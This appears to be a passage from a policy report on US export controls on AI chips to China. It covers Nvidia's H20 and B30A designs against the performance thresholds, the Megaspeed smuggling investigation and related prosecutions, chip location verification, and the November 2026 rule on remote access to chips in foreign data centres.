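| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Main link (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
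| October 2022 test | Licence | Free | Licence | Free | Free |
| October 2023 test | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence | Free |

### How the H20 fits

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is less than half the main limit of 4,800. The lower threshold of 2,400, at which a seller would have had to notify BIS, shaped the chip, and the H20 is 32 points below it. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 also has to keep its performance density under 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9.

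The density limit forced Nvidia to use a lot of silicon, as BIS intended. At a TPP of 2,368, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have had a density above 3.2. Nvidia used a die the size of the H100's and, according to Architects' Tech Alliance, cut 41 per cent of its cores. Peak speed fell by 85 per cent, so the remaining cores must also be much slower. To match the calculating speed of one H100, a customer has to buy almost seven H20s, and TSMC has to make almost seven full-sized dies.

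Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, revealed the H20 23 days after the new rule came out, when Nvidia already had samples. They also described two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, so Nvidia had a product just under each of the rule's lower thresholds. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* gives the L20 a speed of 239 trillion operations per second and a density of 3.1, just under the 3.2 threshold. The L2's density is 5.2, so it could escape notification only with a TPP below 1,600.

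### Why the H20 runs models well

Neither test measured memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory. The H20's is higher than the H100's.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, then do one multiplication and one addition with each. Take a model of 70 billion weights that occupy a byte each, and a chip that is answering one user:

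- H100: 3.4 trillion bytes a second ÷ 70 billion bytes ≈ 49 tokens a second
- H20: 4.0 trillion bytes a second ÷ 70 billion bytes ≈ 57 tokens a second

The H20 comes out about 18 per cent faster than the H100. The arithmetic for 57 tokens takes 8 trillion operations, less than 3 per cent of what the H20 can do in a second, so most of the calculating speed that Nvidia removed would have gone unused here. Patel and colleagues estimate that the H20 is more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. Its larger memory, 96 gigabytes against 80, may explain some of the difference.

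However, companies usually group users' requests, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the group. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its calculating speed at about 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100 reaches its limit at about 290. The H100 is therefore much faster for large groups. It is also faster at reading a long prompt, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, because the chip must keep rereading each user's stored text and can't share that work across the group. The H20 is faster than the H100 only under some conditions, so a company with plenty of both would give them different work.

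Training usually depends on how fast the chip calculates, because the chip processes many tokens at once. The example training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 90 days on about 32,000 H100s or about 217,000 H20s, both at 40 per cent utilisation. The 2023 limits therefore made training in China much more expensive but did far less to restrict the use of finished models.

Training alone doesn't determine who leads in AI, which weakens the case for drawing the line there. Newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their abilities depend partly on how much text a company can generate. Developers also have models attempt thousands of problems and then train them on the successful attempts. Much of that training consists of writing text token by token, which the H20 does well.

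### The 2025 notice and the B30A

In December 2024, BIS required a licence to send separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. The limit was a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and every stack then in production exceeded it, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Chinese chipmakers could no longer freely buy HBM for their own processors, but their customers could still buy H20s, each with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached.

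On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that the requirement covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that it also applied to AMD's MI308. Officials had stopped using interconnect bandwidth as a criterion in 2023 and had never used memory bandwidth before. They said they worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but they later approved limited H20 sales during trade negotiations.

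Nvidia's next designs for China used its newer Blackwell technology. According to Notebookcheck, early versions left out HBM and fast links between chips, which would have kept the designs outside the April notice's limits. The B30A had both features. Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, the B300, contains two large processor dies, and press reports described the B30A as having one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* put the B30A at about half the B300's computing performance and half its memory, or 144 gigabytes.

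Published estimates suggest that the B30A would have exceeded the US export limits, although Tom's Hardware also passed on a report that it would meet them. Briefly's *Nvidia reportedly plotting cut-down B300 for Chinese market* estimated about 7,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, which is a TPP of 28,000, almost six times the limit of 4,800. Removing one of two identical dies also leaves the density unchanged. Nvidia would have needed the government's permission to sell the B30A, so it was aiming for a chip the White House would accept. The Trump administration had hinted that it might allow a Blackwell chip 30 to 50 per cent weaker than the original, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*.

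The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argued that this reduction would achieve little. The think tank expected the B30A to deliver half the B300's performance at half the price, so a Chinese company could buy two for every B300 an American company bought. It estimated that an equally powerful training cluster built with B30As would cost only 20 per cent more, but noted that it was relying on press reports and the real chip might differ. The White House blocked the B30A in November 2025, after Nvidia had already sent samples to some Chinese customers.

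### Fixed limits, moving limits and tests of purpose

A published, fixed limit is the easiest kind for companies to work with. A designer can check a chip against it before paying for production, and a foundry can check the designs it receives. Even so, one company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. A clear limit also helps companies design chips that stay under it, and Nvidia can adapt an existing chip much faster than BIS can write a rule.

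Technical progress makes a fixed limit stricter. On the estimates above, the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but only about 4 per cent of the B300's. This suits the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, but eventually ordinary products reach the limit too. BIS anticipated this in 2023 by exempting chips not designed or marketed for data centres, provided their TPP was under 4,800. A few gaming chips already exceeded that threshold, so their sellers had to notify BIS before sending them to China.

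The performance measure also becomes outdated. The US government and its partners used one formula for computer performance for more than a decade before agreeing to replace it in 2005, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). TPP has a similar weakness now that chips can do 4-bit arithmetic, because it uses a chip's best result at any precision. Most training probably doesn't use 4-bit operations yet, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Counting 8-bit operations instead would raise the H20's performance from about 4 to 6 per cent of the B300's.

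BIS can instead move the limit each time a company designs around it, as it did in 2023 and 2025. Chinese customers can still buy until the next change, which gave them about a year with the A800 and H800 and more than a year with the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, even though the new requirement came before the quarter was over. The change also left Nvidia with stock and purchase commitments for which there was much less demand. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, and NVIDIA (2025) later reported $4.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) notes that Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier curbs.

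More warning would reduce such losses, but it would also give Chinese buyers more time to stockpile. When companies asked for longer notice in their comments on the 2022 rule, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let customers in China buy key chipmaking equipment and stock up on parts before the rule took effect. Any rule would probably face this conflict, because sellers and buyers learn of the change at the same time.

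The limit could also rise over time, for example by allowing any chip up to half as fast as the newest one. Companies could then plan ahead, and would probably write off less stock. But Chinese developers would get a better chip with each new generation, and if a chip half as fast cost half as much, they could make up the difference by buying more.

A test based on what a chip is for, or on whether a sale defeats the aim of the rule, is harder to design around. The American rules already contain some tests of this kind, including the control on parts for supercomputers and the test of whether a company markets a chip for data centres. Mondaq described the 2023 notification system as creating a "gray zone" for chips that stay under the density limit but "contravene the original intention of the rule". The H20 fits that description well, yet it was just outside the range that required notification.

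A purpose test is weak because an AI chip has no single purpose. The same H20 can be used to answer shopping questions or help plan a missile strike, and BIS argues that outsiders can't reliably tell civilian from military users in China. Officials therefore end up judging each chip or sale individually. Companies can't predict these decisions, which gives them a strong reason to lobby, and the decisions become easier to trade for something else.

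A better fixed test would probably set separate limits on calculating speed, memory bandwidth and link speed, and require a licence for a chip that exceeds any one of them. If BIS had done this in 2023, with the memory limit at the H100's level, the H20 would have needed a licence from the start. The 2022 test failed partly because it covered only chips that exceeded both of two limits, so Nvidia could meet whichever was easier. Separate limits would make Nvidia reduce all three measures, leaving a much worse product. They would also catch more chips that pose little danger, such as one with fast memory and hardly any calculating speed, so BIS would still need the notification range below the limits to separate these from the dangerous ones.

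## Megaspeed and the smuggling of Nvidia chips

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China because the chip stayed under the export limits. A Chinese company that wanted a faster chip needed a supplier in a country where the sale was still legal. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sent some of its Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and prosecutors had not charged it by late November 2026. An American official inspected one of its sites in September 2024, but the Commerce Department did not restrict sales to the company until November 2026.

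### A Singapore company with Chinese roots

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traced Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company whose owners include China's central government. In 2023, 7Road split off its overseas business in Singapore, which became Megaspeed. Alice Huang, a former executive of a Shanghai investment fund, took a controlling stake that year, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

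The split mattered legally because a seller needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even for a data centre in Malaysia, but could sell the same chips to a Singaporean company without a licence. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

Between June 2024 and June 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. One early shipment contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips, which Nvidia could no longer freely sell in China. Most of the equipment came from Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, but legal experts told the Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips because it was an American company.

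Other counts are higher. Bloomberg used trade records to estimate Megaspeed's purchases at about $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That figure also includes customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements, so it is not a total of purchases.

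Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes one order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is about $3.45 million a system, close to the price of an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks, the order covered about 32,000 chips, as many as the example training run in the first section needed. Each chip would be considerably faster than an H100. The agreement was to supply computing power from data centres outside China, and Chinese companies could often rent such computing power lawfully at the time.

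### Seventeen months between Nvidia's ban and the government's

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. That September, an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. New equipment often stays boxed until power or cooling is ready, but a company can also show boxed chips to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. US officials passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Malaysian and Singaporean authorities.

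Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarises a chronology that the Commerce and Justice departments later published. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers checked the company's site and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

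Nvidia did not mention this list when the Times asked about Megaspeed four months later. Its spokesman said employees had visited that week and "found no evidence of diversion". Nvidia was publicly vouching for a customer it had stopped supplying. These positions don't contradict each other, because a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution, without proof of wrongdoing.

It is unclear how well Nvidia's ban worked. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. But the Times found from trade records that shipments had stopped by late July 2025. Both accounts could be right if earlier orders were still arriving in June and July, or if other companies in the group made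 purchases that the Times didn't find.

Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have restricted sales to it by every supplier of US-controlled goods. White House and intelligence officials began pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to do so in autumn 2025, according to an Axios report relayed by IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Axios's sources said he resisted because the listing could worsen trade tensions with China. The Commerce Department denied the report's separate claim that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room.

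Bessent made the disagreement public on 13 November 2026, when he said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all favoured a listing, but "Commerce has the pen", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote, and that the Treasury joins its four regular members when appropriate. If the Treasury had joined in this case, it, the State Department and the Pentagon would have had three of the five votes. Bessent's remark suggests that the votes matter less than Commerce's control over bringing a case forward and issuing the rule.

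In early November, newspapers reported a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the spying accusation groundless. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Jensen Huang resigned over the case on 12 November. Five days later, Nvidia's board created a committee to oversee export-control compliance and said it did not intend to bring him back. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump joined its meeting by phone and assured the directors that reinstating him posed no threat to national security.

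The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List the same day. These were its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The seven included Speedmatrix and Apex. BIS will presume denial when it reviews licence applications to supply any of the seven. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

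McGuire noticed that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends an Entity List entry to many foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, he argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to them. A BIS spokesman replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip was now unlawful, wherever it was made (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). BIS seems right about advanced chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out. The omission could still matter for less powerful chips made abroad.

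The listing soon affected Megaspeed's other business partners. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. On 3 December, Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reported that the data-centre operator DayOne was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix and had paused its plans to go public. The Commerce Department could have applied this pressure much earlier.

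### The evidence against Megaspeed

There is good evidence that Megaspeed came out of a Chinese company, bought billions of dollars of restricted hardware and served mostly Chinese customers. A human resources manager at its Singapore office told the Times that most of its clients were Chinese. The evidence that it sent chips to China is much weaker. People familiar with the 2024 inspection told the Times that US officials suspected diversion but had no conclusive evidence, and the contracts Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China.

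The strongest sign of diversion comes from a Bloomberg investigation, cited in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, which reported that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres. Tom's Hardware reported that American officials also noticed that Megaspeed's imports seemed too large for the data centres it had disclosed.

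A rough calculation shows how such a comparison works. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs imply that each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000, including the equipment around it, and draws 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts. At those prices, $2 billion buys about 40,000 to 67,000 chips, which would draw 52 to 120 megawatts. If a company's known sites have only 20 megawatts, most of the chips are switched off or somewhere else, such as a warehouse or a site not disclosed to inspectors.

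Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry found no illicit transfers. BIS and the ministry have not publicly confirmed this, although Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that he had received no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. Lawful renting could also explain much of the Chinese demand. A Chinese developer that could legally use a Blackwell chip in Malaysia had less reason to pay someone to smuggle one to Shanghai.

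### The prosecutions

The Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026. The departments did not identify any of the 17 as a defendant in the Megaspeed case.

In November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China, alleging that they had exported 400 A100s (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, involving 10 supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, according to Fortune (2026).

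The next month, prosecutors announced a larger case against a ring that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. According to The Wire China, many of them were H200s. On the day the case was announced, Trump said Nvidia could sell that model to China.

The largest case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of routing $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. The Wire China reported that the alleged front company accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025.

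The chip numbers in the last column assume $30,000 to $50,000 per chip where prosecutors gave only a sum of money.

| Case announced | Alleged scale | Reported outcome | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two further attempts stopped | Four arrests | 400 exported |
| December 2025 | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner | 3,200 to 5,300 |
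| March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | Co-founder pleaded not guilty | 50,000 to 83,000 |

These numbers include attempts and unproven allegations, so they don't measure how many chips reached China. But if the Supermicro allegations are true, one scheme handled more chips than a developer needs to train a frontier model.

### Estimates of the total

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from court cases, traders' advertisements and interviews with people in the business. In a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Experts told the Times that the total over several years was "perhaps hundreds of thousands".

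A Financial Times investigation separately estimated that sellers had moved $1 billion of controlled chips to China in three months of 2025. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, cited it in a letter asking Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed. At the prices used above, $1 billion corresponds to 20,000 to 33,000 chips, or 80,000 to 133,000 a year if the pace continued. Smugglers charge more than the normal price, so the real number was probably lower.

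The similarity of the two estimates doesn't strongly confirm either one, because they cover different years and both depend on how much smuggling leaves traces that outsiders can find. The range is a better guide than the median. Smuggling supplies a few laboratories and small clusters at the lower end, and could supply several frontier developers at the upper end if they managed to gather the chips in large data centres.

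### Why diverted chips are hard to find

Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers. These companies sell to data-centre operators either directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). Each extra sale puts another company between Nvidia and the user, and a false statement by one buyer can mislead every seller earlier in the chain. Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, but such an audit depends on the customer's cooperation, and its results soon go out of date.

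Governments don't keep a register of where each chip is after its first sale. Customs records usually give a shipment's value and destination, and Nvidia's records may end with the server maker. If a buyer in Malaysia moves the servers to another warehouse, it does not have to tell Nvidia or BIS, although sending them to China would require a licence.

BIS also has few people to carry out inspections. In early 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It needs the host government's consent to visit, and an inspection shows only where the chips were that day.

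Singapore's government may have different priorities from Washington's. Its police say they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although they are investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of Singaporean law. RedState reports that Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it sought American help in tracing servers, and that two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited.

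More inspectors would help, but sellers could also do more. McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the semiconductor industry has nothing like the compliance obligations of banks, which must investigate their customers and report suspicious transactions. Similar duties for chip sellers would make it harder to overlook an unknown company that suddenly orders $2 billion of hardware. They would also slow legitimate sales, and a buyer with convincing paperwork could still get through.

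### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification would let a company or government check remotely where a chip is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes to arrive limits how far from the landmark the chip can be.

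Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be across the border in Johor. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and so can't be in China. An answer from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, and in practice 20 or more, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight.

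A slow answer proves much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in China, but it could also be in Johor, behind a congested network or on a cable that takes a long detour. An operator can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the method is good at confirming that a chip is near a landmark but poor at finding one that isn't. It also needs landmarks close to the chips, because a landmark in California could not show whether a chip was in Malaysia or China.

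A determined smuggler could evade the test in other ways. A chip disconnected from the network can't respond, so inspectors would have to investigate any chip that doesn't. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another computer in Johor could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Even a perfect test would show only where a chip is, not whether a Chinese company is renting it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

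Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025. It would require location verification on advanced chips before export, starting six months after the bill became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips. In late November 2026, bipartisan export-control bills were on track to be attached to the annual defence bill, according to Gulf News. But Schneider noted that several of the bills then before Congress, including the AI Overwatch Act, would do nothing about smuggling.

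Nvidia has opposed compulsory controls built into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would create weaknesses that hackers and hostile states could exploit. The company also has a commercial reason to worry, because China's internet regulator had summoned it a few days earlier to explain possible security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers called for chip tracking.

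That objection is strongest against a kill switch. A location check needs only a signed reply from the chip, and it can work without letting anyone read a customer's data or stop the chip. It still adds software that could contain mistakes, and foreign customers may suspect that the US government will later ask for more. Supporters would need to let outside engineers inspect the system and decide in advance what happens when an honest operator's chip fails the check.

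In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed monitoring software that can estimate where its chips are, partly from signal delays. Blackwell chips were to get it first, and customers choose whether to install it. The software would help an operator find missing equipment or show that it still has what it bought, but smugglers can decline to use it. To prevent this, a seller could make regular location reports a condition of large sales, without waiting for Congress. Chips already abroad would be harder to cover, because the seller would have to persuade their current owners to install the software.

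## Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 remote-access rule

A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia chips without smuggling any. It can rent time on servers in Malaysia, for example, send them its code and training data, and copy the finished weights back to China. An export control on goods covers the movement of chips, and these chips never leave Malaysia. Until November 2026, American law did not clearly forbid this kind of rental.

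### Three years of uncertainty about renting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise cloud companies that the export regulations did not cover computing services, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A seller therefore needed a licence to send an H100 to Shanghai, but a data centre operator in Singapore could let a Shanghai company use one remotely without a licence.

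In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement to advanced chips going anywhere in the world "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another Country Group D:5 country or Macau. This was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The clause, which took effect on 17 November 2023, did not explain whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian company bought it and rented it to the Chinese company. Many companies concluded that it wasn't.

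BIS partly addressed chip rental in May 2025, in a policy statement issued when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), suppliers had to treat it as a "red flag" if their chips would go to a rental company that trained models for Chinese firms. The flag meant a possible forbidden use, either for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models for those uses could be put on the Entity List, but the statement did not ban ordinary commercial rental.

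Dropping the Diffusion Rule also created doubt about whether the 2023 headquarters clause still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, even for subsidiaries operating outside China, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. This settled who could buy chips but left open who could rent them. China's commerce ministry objected four days later, accusing the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

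Congress had considered giving BIS explicit power over rented computing. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). BIS had supported the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

### The rental business in Southeast Asia

Demand for chips moved to China's neighbours during these years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above their rank as economies. It attributes this to data centres that supplied computing power to China and probably, to a lesser extent, to smuggling.

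Several companies can stand between a chip and its user. One owns the building and supplies power and cooling, a service called colocation. Another owns the servers and rents them out, sometimes to a company with its own customers. Megaspeed was one such intermediary between the data-centre operator DayOne and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Nobody has published how much of Malaysia's data-centre capacity Chinese companies use. After the November rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it had no details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare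 GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose their customers, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them.

Much of the capacity serves other customers. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the country's largest cloud operators are mostly Western and use their data centres mainly for their own needs (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

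### Section 744.24 and the 12 million limit

BIS released its rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this unusual wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all.

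The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the general permissions that let some exporters ship without applying for a licence are not available.

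For H100s, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with 757 H100s, but not 758. National Law Review calculated the equivalent for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
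| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount of computing power for frontier AI. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed in the first section, 757 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or 12 per cent of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. If the 440 Blackwell systems in Megaspeed's contract with Apex were full racks of B200s, that order alone was 95 times the limit. The May 2025 guidance focused on data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s and their supporting equipment would draw only 1 to 1.4 megawatts on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures.

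Under the limit, a company could still use 757 H100s to adapt an existing model, train a small one, or run a finished model for many customers. TPP also measures speed rather than the total amount of computing done. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below the limit, while one that rents 10,000 for a week exceeds it, even though the first company gets about 18 times as much computing.

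The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. On National Law Review's reading, section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 chips in Virginia, because those chips have not been exported. American authorities can at least inspect a data centre there without asking another government.

### Linked data centres and the customer's customer

An operator could try to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings. BIS therefore adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The link can be digital as well as physical, so software that distributes jobs among distant sites may be enough to link them.

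The limit also covers indirect use. If a French company rents 2,000 H100s in Johor and trains a model on them under contract to a company in Beijing, the chips are being used "for" the Chinese company, even if the data centre's only customer is French. Holland & Knight note that BIS's explanation of the rule also covers customers that provide models to a Chinese company. The limit might therefore apply if the French company sold Chinese businesses access to its own chatbot. A chip seller would have to ask the data centre who its customers were, and then find out who those customers were working for.

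### What suppliers and operators have to know

A supplier violates section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge", which the export regulations define broadly. BIS has also made it much harder to plead ignorance, because a supplier must now obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control. BIS said this would prevent evasion "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and Megaspeed was such a spinoff.

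If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know about the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. An honest colocation operator that doesn't know who rents its tenants' servers could therefore lose its supply of chips.

Operators have their own duties, even if someone else imported the chips. For example, a Thai data centre that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen two years later. BIS classes this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips have not moved.

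Operators that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant", though it seems to mean the 12 million limit. BIS also did not specify which prohibition these licences would lift.

### The 50 per cent test

BIS used the same rule to reinterpret the headquarters clause of October 2023. It now says the clause has always treated a chip as "for" a Chinese company if that company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, which BIS defines as using more than half of its computing power. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the clause "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to the Chinese company itself. BIS advised companies that had violated the clause to report themselves.

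The new limit and the older clause catch different arrangements. In these examples, one Chinese company rents H100s from a foreign data centre:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the Chinese company rents | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | No (4.7 million) | Yes (75%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No (10%) |
| 10,000 | 500 | No (7.9 million) | No (5%) |

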